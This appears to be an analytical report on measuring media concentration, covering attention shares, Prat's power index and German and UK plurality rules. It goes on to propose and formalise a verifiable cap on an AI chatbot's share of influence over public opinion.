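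A source's attention share resembles the average weight people directly give it, except that it leaves out the weight they give to friends and to their own opinions. If everyone followed the same mix of news and no news source ever revised its opinion, a source's influence share could not exceed its attention share. This is because the sources would divide the media's joint influence, which is at most 100%, in proportion to attention (derived here).

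A source can also influence people second-hand. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, point out that people who never watch Fox News may hear about its reports from friends or other outlets. A news agency that wrote every story in the imaginary country would have an attention share of zero, because nobody would read it directly.

### From attention to votes

Prat also converts attention into a media power index, which is the largest election lead that a biased source could wipe out. Suppose candidate B would win a fraction s of the votes if all reporting were fair. A source with an attention share of a then backs candidate A and wins over a fraction a of all voters, so B keeps only (1 − a)s. The result is a draw if this equals a half, which means that s = 1/(2(1 − a)). B's lead under fair reporting would have been 2s − 1, so the power index is

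π = a/(1 − a)

With an attention share of 18.75%, TV2 could turn a 61.5% to 38.5% defeat into a draw. TV1, with 50%, could force a draw even if every voter would otherwise have chosen B (derived here).

The index is an upper bound and does not predict what a source will do. In *Media Power*, Prat (2015) derives it from a model in which the owner cares only about winning the election, voters suspect nothing, and nobody switches to another source. The simple formula also assumes that each voter remembers just one news item.

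Voters who remember more can be easier to mislead. Suppose 60% of honest news items favour B, and one of a voter's four sources reports only items that favour A. Then 55% of the items that reach the voter favour A (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4). If such voters remember one item each, A gets 55% of their votes, but if they remember a great many, A gets all of them (derived here). In one of Prat's examples, this effect raises the power index of a website with a 15% attention share from 0.18 to 0.5.

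Prat calculated the index for US companies from a 2012 telephone survey of about 3,000 people. Even by the simple formula, News Corp, which owned Fox News, could have overturned a lead of 22 percentage points, enough to change the result of almost every US presidential election. Comcast could have overturned a lead of 15 points and Time Warner a lead of 12. Assuming that voters remember more items roughly doubled the figures but hardly changed the ranking.

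Real effects may be much smaller. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in places where it became available between 1996 and 2000. If 0.7 points is the most the channel could achieve, its power index is 0.014, and at most 8.5% of voters are naive enough to believe whatever they hear. On that assumption, Prat estimates a 9% chance that News Corp could swing a presidential election.

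By Prat's calculation, a later estimate by Martin and Yurukoglu implies a power index of 0.087 for Fox News, about six times the earlier figure. A study of partisan newspapers that opened or closed in the United States between 1869 and 2004 found no effect on how people voted. Two sources with equal shares of attention can therefore have very different amounts of influence, and how much people believe is far more uncertain than what they watch.

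### Attention in 36 countries

Kennedy and Prat calculated attention shares from an online survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries, which the polling firm YouGov conducted for the Reuters Institute in January and February 2017. Respondents ticked the news sources they had used in the past week. The survey did not ask how long they had spent on each, so Kennedy and Prat divided each person's attention equally among that person's sources. They then added together the shares of outlets with the same owner.

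| Country | Organisation | Reach | Attention share | Power index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | BBC | 79% | 25.1% | 0.34 |
| Germany | ARD (public broadcaster) | 60% | 11.6% | 0.13 |
| Germany | Bertelsmann | 57% | 10.4% | 0.12 |
| United States | News Corp | 46% | 10.4% | 0.12 |
| United States | Facebook | 52% | 5.8% | 0.06 |
| Brazil (cities) | Facebook | 76% | 8.5% | 0.09 |

Reach is the percentage of people who use a source at all. In the United States, Facebook reached more people than News Corp but had little more than half of News Corp's attention share, because people who got news from Facebook also followed more sources.

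On average, the largest organisation in a country had an attention share of about 12%, and in every country it had at least 8%. If a quarter of voters were naive, a source with an 8% share could still move 1% of the vote. Of the 88 organisations that ranked among the top three in their country, 72 were mainly television broadcasters and only four were mainly internet companies.

Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared attention shares gives an effective number of sources, as it does with influence shares. By Kennedy and Prat's figures, this was about 9 in Denmark, 21 in Germany and 37 in Greece (derived here). These numbers are too high wherever outlets copy each other, because the calculation counts every organisation as independent.

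Richer and better-educated people tend to follow more sources. Kennedy and Prat's model predicts about ten sources for a man with a high income and a graduate degree, and about six for a woman with a low income and no degree. A source therefore gets a larger attention share from the same number of people if they follow few other sources.

The BBC's measured share depends heavily on the choice of survey. Its power index was 0.34 in the online survey but 0.65 in a face-to-face survey from 2016. These correspond to attention shares of 25% and 39%, so the BBC would have met a 30% cap in the first survey and exceeded it in the second (derived here). Respondents to the online survey reported consuming more news, which leaves a smaller fraction of their attention for any one source. Kennedy and Prat consider the two surveys broadly consistent because they rank the main organisations similarly, but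 a cap also depends on the level of each share.

### Why concentrated media are cheaper to capture

A cap may also make it harder for a government to buy favourable coverage, which economists call media capture. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Prat sketches a model in which a politician wants to hide a scandal that any of n independent outlets could report. If all the others stay silent, an outlet that publishes gets the whole benefit of the scoop, so the politician has to pay every outlet that full amount. If a scoop is worth $1 million, silencing three outlets costs $3 million and silencing 30 costs $30 million (derived here).

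Vladimiro Montesinos, head of security under Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, kept detailed records of payments to most of the country's television networks and newspapers in return for neutral or positive coverage. A government can also win such coverage with a policy that helps a media owner's business.

Comparisons between countries fit the model. The most senior elected politician stays in office for about five years on average where the five largest newspapers have less than 75% of the audience, and for over ten where they have more. This is only a correlation, and long-serving leaders may also help friendly owners expand.

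The risk of capture is a reason for a cap even when the cap would not make the crowd more accurate. If no source may have more than a tenth of the influence, anyone who wants to control all of it has to win over at least ten sources (derived here). This only helps if the sources have different owners, because a single deal can silence ten outlets that belong to one company. Prat also warns that ownership limits can't stop a sufficiently powerful autocrat and do little about owners with larger interests elsewhere. A car manufacturer that owns a newspaper might trade favorable coverage for a tariff on imported cars.

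### How many people get news from chatbots

In 2026, 10% of people used an AI chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its Digital News Report. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Use ranged from 5% in the oldest age group to 17% in the youngest.

Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe. Asking follow-up questions was the most common use of chatbots in 33 of 45 markets, but Canadians and Britons most often asked for summaries, and people in Taiwan and South Korea most often asked for the news itself.

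A source's share of attention can't exceed its reach, so all chatbots together had at most 10% of people's attention to news. The true figure may be closer to 1%. People in the 2017 survey followed about seven sources on average. If chatbot users follow seven other sources and divide their attention evenly, chatbots get an eighth of their attention, or 1.25% of the whole population's (derived here). Chatbot users tend to follow the news closely, so they may use more than seven other sources.

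These figures are a poor measure of influence, which depends on what people do with the answers. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable. The answer could affect for years how much weight a reader gives a newspaper, but an attention share would count only the minute or so the reader spent on the question.

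In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about chatbots' sources, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. So roughly half of the users do not check regularly (derived here), and they will probably not notice if a chatbot misreports a newspaper's story.

The survey also separates chatbots from search engines, although search engines now show AI-written summaries too. Most AI use is unrelated to news. Across six countries, weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. An inspector who relied on news surveys would miss any influence chatbots have on what people believe about medicines or investments.

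### Do forecasters follow the models?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for influence itself on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated opinions, the three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models, and adding more models like them would never raise that number above 1.3 (derived here). All three also tended to overestimate the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

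Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty. The correlation was almost the same, at 0.78.

The correlation still overstates how often the models made the same mistake. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance will have the same error on each toss, either 0.5 or -0.5. Their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither could have done better (derived here).

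Part of the models' error seems to have been avoidable. The Metaculus community had an average squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. But the comparison somewhat favored the community, which could follow the news, while the models got only the title and background of each question.

To see whether people had started to follow the models, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but also towards the correct answers, which the models sometimes gave.

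After adjusting for movement towards the truth, Spiro estimated a pull of 0.023, meaning that the community moved about 0.23 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points between its earlier forecast and the models' answer. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the true pull may have been zero. There may also have been a real pull that the study was too small to detect, since a study of this size would detect a pull of 0.023 only 23% of the time.

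If we read the pull as a rough influence share, even the top of the interval would stay within a cap of 0.1 (derived here). But this is weak evidence about today's chatbots. The three models did not exist in early 2023, so Spiro's test uses their answers to stand in for what the first version of ChatGPT would have said. The models are now old, and the public had used ChatGPT for only two months when the comparison ended.

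Metaculus is also an unlikely place to find such an effect. Its forecasters are unusually skilled, and they had little reason to defer to a model that was less accurate than they were. The site combines their forecasts into a median, which barely moves if a minority copies a chatbot. People who know nothing about a subject may follow a chatbot much more closely.

Spiro also found signs that the models had learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT came out, the community overestimated the chance of events in technology by 25 percentage points, and so did the models. The two sets of biases correlated at 0.87 across five subject areas, though five are too few to be sure of the pattern.

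### The US Diversity Index

In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting, tried to measure media concentration across all platforms with a single Diversity Index. It used data from the ratings company Nielsen to give television 33.8% of the weight, newspapers 28.8%, radio 24.9% and the internet 12.5%. It divided each platform's weight equally among the outlets in a local market. In a city with five radio stations, each got a fifth of 24.9%, or 4.98%. An owner's score was the sum of its outlets' shares.

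The commission had measured how widely people used each platform, but not how they divided their attention among the outlets on it. In New York City, *The New York Times* therefore got the same weight as the *Staten Island Advance*, a local newspaper. The index also did not account for whether an outlet's audience had other sources or whether the outlet carried much news. In Prat's imaginary country, TV1 and TV2 would have got the same score.

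A federal appeals court rejected the index in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*, finding "several irrational assumptions and inconsistencies" in the method. The judges did not object to the goal of measuring concentration across platforms.

The older US limits apply to television, radio and newspapers separately, or to particular combinations of them. They worked fairly well while those platforms were dominant, and in effect they prevented the three national television networks from merging. But as Prat points out in the Knight essay, they would not stop Facebook from buying Fox News.

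### Fox's bid for Sky

Ordinary competition law doesn't fill the gap, because it protects customers from higher prices. If TV1 bought one of the online sources in the imaginary country, its attention share would rise from 50% to 56.25%. A competition authority would probably approve the purchase, since a television channel and a website barely compete for customers.

In 2017, Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to take over the broadcaster Sky. The European Commission examined the deal's effect on competition and approved it. The British government then asked its Competition and Markets Authority to examine the effect on media plurality, meaning whether enough different people would control the news.

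The authority used a survey by the media regulator Ofcom of which news sources 2,894 people in the United Kingdom used. Sky had about 6% of attention and Murdoch's News Corp about 3%. Together they would have had roughly 10% and ranked third, behind the BBC and ITN.

No fixed cap applied, and the authority also considered how each organisation was run. The BBC's funding and governance oblige it to be impartial, and ITN's news went out on three channels with separate editors. The authority therefore worried more about a Murdoch company with 10% than about the larger BBC. It concluded that the deal might harm the public interest and should go ahead only if Fox sold Sky News.

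The Knight essay describes the merger as blocked, but the government cleared Fox's bid in July 2018, on condition that Sky News go to Disney. Comcast then outbid Fox in an auction that September and bought Sky, so the condition the review had secured never took effect.

### Germany's 30% threshold

Germany's state media treaty, an agreement among the 16 federal states, sets a numerical threshold. It presumes that a company has dominant power over opinion if its channels average 30% of the television audience over a year. The company can try to rebut this presumption, so it is weaker than an absolute ban.

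According to Media Ownership Monitor's *Rechtliche Bestandsaufnahme*, Germany's constitutional court has recognised that merger control alone can't prevent such dominance in broadcasting. Preventing it is the job of the KEK, a media-concentration commission that the states set up in 1997. The KEK adds up the audience shares of all the channels a company controls.

The two largest private groups are each below the threshold. In 2024, RTL had 21.5% of the television audience and ProSiebenSat.1 had 14.2% (Gounalakis 2025, *Social Media, KI & Co*). If they merged, they would exceed the threshold with 35.7% (derived here). Public broadcasters had 52.3%, but the KEK oversees only private television.

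Audience share is a poor measure of attention to news. It includes viewing of films and sport, and it leaves out everything people read or watch outside television. Bertelsmann, the owner of RTL, had an attention share of 10.4% in Kennedy and Prat's 2017 data, about half RTL's share of television viewing in 2024. A chatbot has no television audience, so it would stay below the threshold even if everyone in Germany relied on it.

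The KEK itself has criticised the rule. Its July 2025 report, summarised in *KEK media concentration report documents new threats to diversity of opinion* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2025), concluded that a law centred on broadcast television is inadequate now that people increasingly use large online platforms. KEK chair Gounalakis adds that people aged 14 to 29 spend almost three times as long on social-media videos as on broadcast television. Gounalakis also describes AI as a "concentration accelerator", because the large platforms already have the enormous data sets that AI developers need.

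European law is now moving in the same direction. The European Media Freedom Act provides for media merger reviews that cover all types of media together, although Gounalakis notes that the Act contains no sanctions.

### What the new German treaty would change

The German states are revising their treaty in two parts. In its June 2025 draft of the first part, the states' joint broadcasting commission (Rundfunkkommission der Länder, 2025) explicitly left changes to media-concentration law for later.

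The June 2026 version of that part, in the Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), makes only two changes to the section on dominant opinion power. It deletes the words "in television" from the heading and requires the KEK to keep a public database of who owns which media. The threshold stays the same. The states plan to sign this version by January 2027.

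The second part is more ambitious. Meese (2025) reports in *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty* that the states said in October 2025 they wanted to develop media-concentration law further and include platforms in it. For AI services that act as sources of news or opinion, they considered compulsory source links and checks of answers against reliable sources. Those measures would make errors easier to spot but would not limit how much influence one service has.

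The states' broadcasting commission adopted a new draft treaty on 17 September 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Einigung auf neuen Staatsvertrag für die digitale Medienwelt* (2026). The states want it to regulate providers of AI-based information systems, taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported the same day.

The consultation draft would also reduce the KEK to an advisory body and transfer its powers to the heads of the state media authorities, according to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt*, from November 2026. The KEK has pressed for rules covering platforms and AI, but it would no longer decide cases under them.

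## Turning the cap into a specification that can be checked

Germany's 30% threshold is easy to apply because the treaty defines what to count. A cap on an AI system's share of influence needs a similar definition. It also needs a rule for missing information, since no inspector will ever know exactly how much everyone in a country relies on everyone else.

### The formal statement

Let W be an influence network, A the susceptibilities of the people in it, and S(W, A) the system's influence share in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Let K be the set of all pairs (W, A) that are consistent with the data. The cap is then (derived here):

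S(W, A) ≤ c for every (W, A) in K

An inspector finds the largest and smallest shares that the pairs in K give the system. The system passes if the largest is at most c and fails if the smallest is above c. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Poor data make K larger and passing harder, so a developer whose system has little influence has a reason to release its usage records. The rule also needs a confidence level, such as 95%, because almost any network could have produced a noisy survey by chance.

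The statement applies to one topic, one population and one period. A system with an average share of 5% across all medical questions could have 60% on a single new drug, and a community can depend heavily on the system even if the national average is low. The long-run share is the cautious choice because a stubborn source's influence only grows from round to round within a discussion (derived here). The period also matters in Bos and Bosi's model of AI errors. When people mostly hear from others like themselves, keeping errors small over a limited period takes a stronger filter on AI output, although the condition for long-run stability stays the same.

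The rule must also define what counts as a single source. Products that run on the same trained model count as one source, just as copies of an agent do, so three such apps with 4% of influence each would together exceed a 10% cap.

Rival models are harder to classify because their errors overlap only partly. If two systems have shares s₁ and s₂, typical errors of the same size, and an error correlation of r, together they typically move the group by √(s₁² + s₂² + 2rs₁s₂) times that error. Two rivals with 8% each act like one source with 11% if their errors are uncorrelated, or 15% if the correlation is 0.77, as Spiro found among older models. Adding the shares gives 16%, which is simpler and never understates the joint effect (derived here).

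An AI system's share of influence also has to include text that people read without knowing it came from the system. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that some earlier models treat an AI system as a separate member of the network with a fixed opinion, which leaves out its edits to other people's messages. Suppose people give a system's own answers a direct weight of 2% and social media posts a weight of 50%. The system wrote 5% of the posts outright, which adds 2.5%. It also edited 40% of the remaining posts, moving each a tenth of the way towards its own position, which adds 1.9%. Its total direct weight is therefore 6.4%. At a susceptibility of 0.5, its share is 6%, compared with 2% if only its own answers are counted (derived here).

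### A bound that needs no map of the network

An inspector can calculate an upper limit on the system's share of influence without knowing who talks to whom. If everyone gives the system a direct weight of at most β, including through hidden text, and has a susceptibility of at most a, where a < 1, then the system's share is at most aβ/(1 − a(1 − β)). The share equals this limit when everyone's weight is exactly β and susceptibility is exactly a, so β and a alone can't give a tighter limit.

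To prove this, let vᵢ be the weight of the system's answer in person i's final opinion, bᵢ the direct weight person i gives the system, and wᵢⱼ the direct weight they give person j. Then

vᵢ = aᵢ(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ)

Let i be the person with the largest such weight, and call that weight M. Nobody whom i listens to has a weight above M, and i gives other people a total of 1 − bᵢ, so

M ≤ aᵢ(bᵢ + (1 − bᵢ)M)

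Since M is at most 1, raising bᵢ to β and aᵢ to a can't make the right-hand side smaller. So M ≤ a(β + (1 − β)M), and solving for M gives

M ≤ aβ / (1 − a(1 − β))

The system's share is the average of everyone's vᵢ, which can't exceed the largest one (derived here).

The bound therefore applies to every individual as well as to the average. The same argument works one round at a time, so the bound holds after any number of rounds, even if people change whom they listen to, provided the limits β and a hold throughout and people's starting opinions stay fixed.

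The limits on direct weight for identical people therefore apply to any network. Under a 10% cap, the limit is about 11% at a susceptibility of 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.9. The next table shows how strongly the result depends on susceptibility when the direct weight is at most 5% (derived here).

| Highest susceptibility | Largest possible share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 49% |
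| 0.99 | 83% |

A small increase in susceptibility, from 0.9 to 0.99, cuts the weight people keep on their own starting opinions from 10% to 1%. If a survey put the highest susceptibility between 0.91 and 0.99, one source's largest possible share of influence could be anywhere from 34% to 83% (derived here).

A few devoted users can also make the bound useless, since one person with a susceptibility of 1 raises it to 100%. The remedy is to treat such people as copies of the system. Suppose a fraction f of the population exceeds the limits, and everyone else gives these people a total weight of at most φ. The others then give the system and its copies at most β + φ, so the share is at most

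f + (1 − f) × a(β + φ) / (1 − a(1 − β − φ))

With a at 0.5 and β at 3%, devoted users who make up 2% of the population and receive 2% of everyone else's weight bring the limit to 6.7%. If they are popular commentators who receive 20% of that weight, the limit rises to 20% (derived here). An inspector who can't map the whole network should therefore at least find out how prominent the heaviest users are.

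### Estimating reliance and susceptibility

The bound also equals h/(h + k), where h = aβ is the part of a revised opinion that comes directly from the system, and k = 1 − a is the part that comes from the person's starting opinion. An inspector therefore needs only the ratio of h to k, which four kinds of data could help estimate.

| Method | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Advice experiments | Estimates before and after people see the system's answer | Researchers |
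| Usage logs | How often people ask, and about what | The developer |
| Self-reports | Each person's account of who influenced them | Researchers who study small groups |
| Network identification | Many people's opinions on many topics, before and after discussion | Mostly social media platforms |

Advice experiments are the most direct way to measure the weight people give a source. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people forecast figures for a city, saw a recommendation and forecast again. They gave a weight of about 0.65 to advice they thought came from an organisation's AI system, and 0.55 to advice from a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When they saw advice from both AI systems, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

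These weights apply only when someone has obtained the advice. In some rounds, participants had to take an extra step to consult the personal assistant, and some never tried while others tried and failed. Everyday reliance is therefore roughly the chance of getting an answer multiplied by the weight given to it. Someone who gets the system's answer in a tenth of rounds and gives it a weight of 0.65 has an h of 0.065. If k is 0.5, the system's share is 11.5%. The uncertainty range for the 0.65 estimate is 0.42 to 0.79, so the share could be anywhere from 7.7% to 13.6%, and an experiment of this size could not settle whether the system meets a 10% cap (derived here).

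A weight measured on quiz questions with feedback may also be wrong for disputes about policy, where nobody supplies the answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that people in longer conversations adjust to an assistant's reliability only if they learn the correct answers.

Asking people how much they trust a system is no substitute for measuring its influence on what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, discussed it with another person, or got no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. An inspector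 who relied on the ratings would have overestimated the chatbots' influence on donations.

Usage logs record how often people consult a system but not whether they believe it, and they miss hidden AI text altogether. They do show which topics people ask about and how unevenly use is spread, which helps identify the devoted users.

Other advisers may also adjust their advice to counter the system. Liu and Sinchaisri prove that an adviser who expects clients to consult an AI assistant should shift their own recommendation in the opposite direction. The adviser can't cancel the assistant's effect completely without knowing which clients will consult it. If half do, and they give it a third of the weight, the best shift reduces the typical error from 24% to 20% of the gap between the assistant's answer and the adviser's target (derived here from Liu and Sinchaisri's formula). A calculation based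 only on weights would leave out this adjustment and slightly overstate the assistant's influence.

### Recovering a network from opinions

*Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues, 2020) reviews ways to estimate an entire influence network. In small groups, researchers can ask people how much each member influenced them. In an experiment by Friedkin and Johnsen, 30 groups of four people each discussed 15 dilemmas about risk, such as how to invest an inheritance. After each discussion, participants divided up a set of chips to show how much they and the others had influenced their final opinion. With these chip allocations as weights, the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely predicted the final opinions. This method doesn't work for large networks, because nobody could divide chips among everyone they had heard from in a year.

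For larger groups, one approach fits the model to opinions recorded round by round. It needs long, complete records, and losing one person's data generally means starting again. A second approach uses only opinions before and after discussion, but on many topics. If each person listens to few others and the inspector already knows everyone's susceptibility, a sufficient number of topics is proportional to the largest number of people anyone listens to, multiplied by the logarithm of the population. When everyone has the same susceptibility a, it is also proportional to ((1 + a)/(1 − a))². This factor is 9 at a susceptibility of 0.5, 361 at 0.9 and almost 40,000 at 0.99 (derived here). The method therefore needs the most data where the bound is most sensitive to susceptibility. Ravazzi and colleagues also report a conjecture that it is harder to recover networks with a few very well-connected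 members, which are the networks a cap is meant to detect.

Random samples of opinions over time are a third possibility. The errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, so halving them takes four times as much data.

Opinions before and after a discussion can't reveal susceptibilities and weights separately, but an inspector who caps a source's long-run share doesn't need to separate them. For example, members of one group might have a susceptibility of 0.5 and give a chatbot a direct weight of 0.1. Members of another might have a susceptibility of 0.75, give the chatbot a weight of 0.033 and put most of the remaining weight on their own current opinions. The second group changes its mind half as fast, but the chatbot's long-run share is 9.1% in both. Slowing people down in this way never changes anyone's long-run share (derived here). An inspector who caps the share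 after a fixed number of rounds does need to know how fast opinions change.

An inspector who cares about only one system also doesn't need to reconstruct the network. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, moving a system's answer by d moves the average final opinion by the system's share times d. A developer could therefore vary its system's forecasts at random, within the range that experts consider plausible, and measure how far the average public opinion moves. Suppose the forecasts vary by a typical 10 points on 100 questions, and the public's average on each question also varies by a typical 2 points for unrelated reasons. The standard error of the estimated share is then (2/10)/√100, or 0.02. A measured share of 5% would have a 95% interval of about 1% to 9% and would pass a 10% cap (derived here). However, the developer would be deliberately shading its answers to the public, so such a test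 could cover only questions where a small change does no harm.

### When people say only yes or no

Surveys and posts often show only whether someone is for or against something. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (Xing, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely what it means for the model to be consistent with such data. In the model, each person has a hidden opinion between 0 and 1 and answers yes if it is above a threshold such as 0.5. The method divides the possible starting opinions and susceptibilities into a finite grid, runs the model from each combination, and compares the simulated answers with the ones people gave. If no combination on a fine enough grid fits within a set tolerance, the inspector can rule out the whole family of models, but a fit shows only that the family might be right.

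The method assumes that the inspector already knows the network approximately, and it needs a finer grid when people are more susceptible. If everybody receives as much weight as they give, the network has an error of 0.01, and the grid has 100 steps each for starting opinions and susceptibilities, the grid's opinions can have a typical error of 0.05 when susceptibility is 0.5 and 0.25 when it is 0.9. Testing every combination is also impossible for more than a few people. With only ten steps for each quantity, ten people have more than 10²⁰ combinations (derived here), so an inspector would have to assume that similar people have similar susceptibilities.

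A yes-or-no survey can test a 10% cap only if it includes people who were nearly undecided (derived here). If a chatbot's answer is a firm yes, people who already agreed will still say yes however little they listen to it. Someone who starts at 0.3 switches to yes only if the chatbot makes up at least 29% of their final opinion, assuming the other people they hear from also average 0.3. For someone who starts at 0.44, the figure is about 10%.

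### The worst case over a partly known network

Once an inspector has a range for each weight, they need to find the network within those ranges that gives the system the largest share. Influence shares equal PageRank scores when everyone has the same susceptibility, so this is almost the same problem that computer scientists have studied for web pages.

Csáji, Jungers and Blondel (2009), in *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection*, ask how high or low a page's score could be if some links are unknown, for example because a server is down. Checking every possibility is impractical, since 50 unknown links allow about 10¹⁵ networks. But a page's score is one divided by the average number of steps a random walk takes to return to it, so the highest score comes from the links that bring the walk back soonest on average. Standard methods can find these links in polynomial time, so the work grows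 manageably with the size of the network. The problem becomes NP-hard if some pairs of links exclude each other, as when a household subscribes to one of two newspapers but never both.

In *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization*, Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010) let the strength of each link vary continuously, which suits influence weights better. If the limits apply to each page's links separately, finding the highest or lowest possible score takes little longer than calculating PageRank once. They tested their methods on about 400,000 web pages from universities in New Zealand.

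The same idea works for a stubborn chatbot (derived here). The calculation starts by assuming that the chatbot has no influence on anyone. Each step has every person put as much weight as their limits allow on the chatbot, then on whichever other people it currently influences most, and then recalculates everyone's vᵢ. Susceptibilities can start at their upper limits, since Tian and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper that raising one person's susceptibility never reduces anyone else's share. Each step multiplies the remaining error by at most a, so at a susceptibility of 0.9 it takes at most 66 steps to get within 0.001 of the answer, even for millions of people.

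Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl each have a susceptibility of at most 0.5. Ann gives a chatbot a weight between 0.1 and 0.3, and Bob and Carl each give it at most 0.1. Each person splits the remaining weight between the other two in unknown proportions. The table shows the chatbot's share under different assumptions, calculated for this report.

| What the inspector assumes | Chatbot's share |
|---|---|
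| Lowest weights, Bob and Carl listen only to each other | 2% |
| Middle of each range, rest split evenly | 9% |
| Worst case within the ranges | 16% |
| Bound without a map, with β at 0.3 | 23% |

In the worst case, Bob and Carl give all their remaining weight to Ann, the chatbot's heaviest user. The chatbot's share then exceeds a 10% cap, so it fails the specification, which requires the worst case to meet the cap. A best guess would meet the cap, and so does the lowest possible share, so we can't tell from the data whether the actual share does.

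Usage logs might also show how much all three rely on the chatbot in total, which would link their ranges. An inspector can ignore this link and still get a valid upper limit, though a more cautious one than necessary (derived here). The inspector can't ignore susceptibility, because even a perfect map of the weights would leave the influence share of a chatbot that reaches everyone almost entirely undetermined (derived here). Boudourides leaves estimating susceptibilities from repeated opinion surveys to future work.

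### Bringing a share down to the cap

If a system exceeds its cap, someone has to change the network's weights. In *Enforcing Katz and PageRank Centrality Measures in Complex Networks*, Cipolla, Durastante and Meini (2024) calculate the smallest change to the weights that gives every member a chosen score. They measure the size of the change by combining the sum of the squared adjustments, which favours many small adjustments, with the sum of their absolute sizes, which favours changing only a few links. This is a quadratic programming problem, a standard type that software can solve for large networks.

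For Katz centrality, a relative of PageRank, rescaling existing links is always enough as long as everyone has at least one link. For PageRank, some people may also have to give weight to themselves. Suppose that Ann and Carl listen only to Bob, Bob splits his attention between them, and everyone has a susceptibility of 0.75. Bob's share is 48%. Because Ann and Carl have no one else to listen to, the only way to make the shares equal is for each of them to put half their weight on their own current opinion (derived here). In other cases the method also has to change PageRank's damping parameter, which corresponds to everyone's susceptibility, although Cipolla and colleagues found that this was hardly needed on real networks.

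Changing a few links can be much easier than changing many. In the earlier example of 100 columnists and their 10,000 readers, reducing the columnists' direct weight on the chatbot from 50% to 10% would cut its influence after two rounds from 50% to 10%, even if the readers changed nothing (derived here).

Another option is to leave the network alone and change how firmly people hold to their opinions. In *Robust Opinion Maximization*, Theologis, Terzi and colleagues (2026) look for the levels of stubbornness that make a population's average opinion as favourable as possible when some starting opinions may turn out worse than expected. They first choose the best influence shares, then calculate the stubbornness that produces them. The computation takes minutes for a million people. If everyone seems equally favourable but any one person's opinion could turn out to be worthless, the best plan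 spreads influence equally (derived here from their formula). The strictest possible cap would produce the same arrangement. But the method is meant for moving public opinion, so a campaign could use it as easily as a regulator could.

All these calculations assume that somebody can set the weights or susceptibilities. The operator of a team of AI agents can set them, and could either apply such a solution directly or use the pricing rule that Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested. Nobody can set them for a country, where a weight is one person's trust in another.

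### What a developer can and cannot promise

A developer can guarantee some parts of the specification. It can disclose every product that runs on a given model, mark the text its systems produce, keep usage records by topic and publish its retraining dates. It can also refuse to write thousands of social media posts for one customer, which limits the amount of text whose source is hidden. An auditor can check each of these promises by inspecting the company.

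Reliance, susceptibility and the links between people depend on the public, so a developer can promise only a conditional result, such as "while nobody gives our system a direct weight above 5% and nobody's susceptibility exceeds 0.6, its share stays below 7%". The proof above shows that this limit follows from the conditions, and regular surveys have to check that the conditions hold. At that susceptibility, a direct weight of 7.4% would bring the bound to 10%. If the highest direct weight were rising from 5% by one percentage point a year, the developer would have a little over two years to respond (derived here).

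Such a promise would also need a rule about responsibility. A system can exceed the cap without its developer doing anything, for example when a rival shuts down and the rival's users switch to it. It would be unreasonable to fine the developer for this, but the public would be just as exposed to the system's errors as if the developer had sought the extra influence. A regulator could require the developer to respond within a set time, for example by testing the system more strictly or sending users to other sources, and penalise only a failure to respond.

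### A false pass and a false failure

A system can meet the cap at every inspection and still mislead the public. Suppose people discuss inflation every month, and a chatbot has an 8% share of the influence on each discussion, under a cap of 10%. Each month, people start from the opinions they reached the month before, which already reflect the chatbot's earlier influence. If it keeps giving the same answer, it accounts for 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, of what people believe after ten months. If that answer is 10 points too high and people would otherwise have been right, they end up 5.7 points too high (derived here). Measuring the chatbot's cumulative influence from a fixed date would reveal this.

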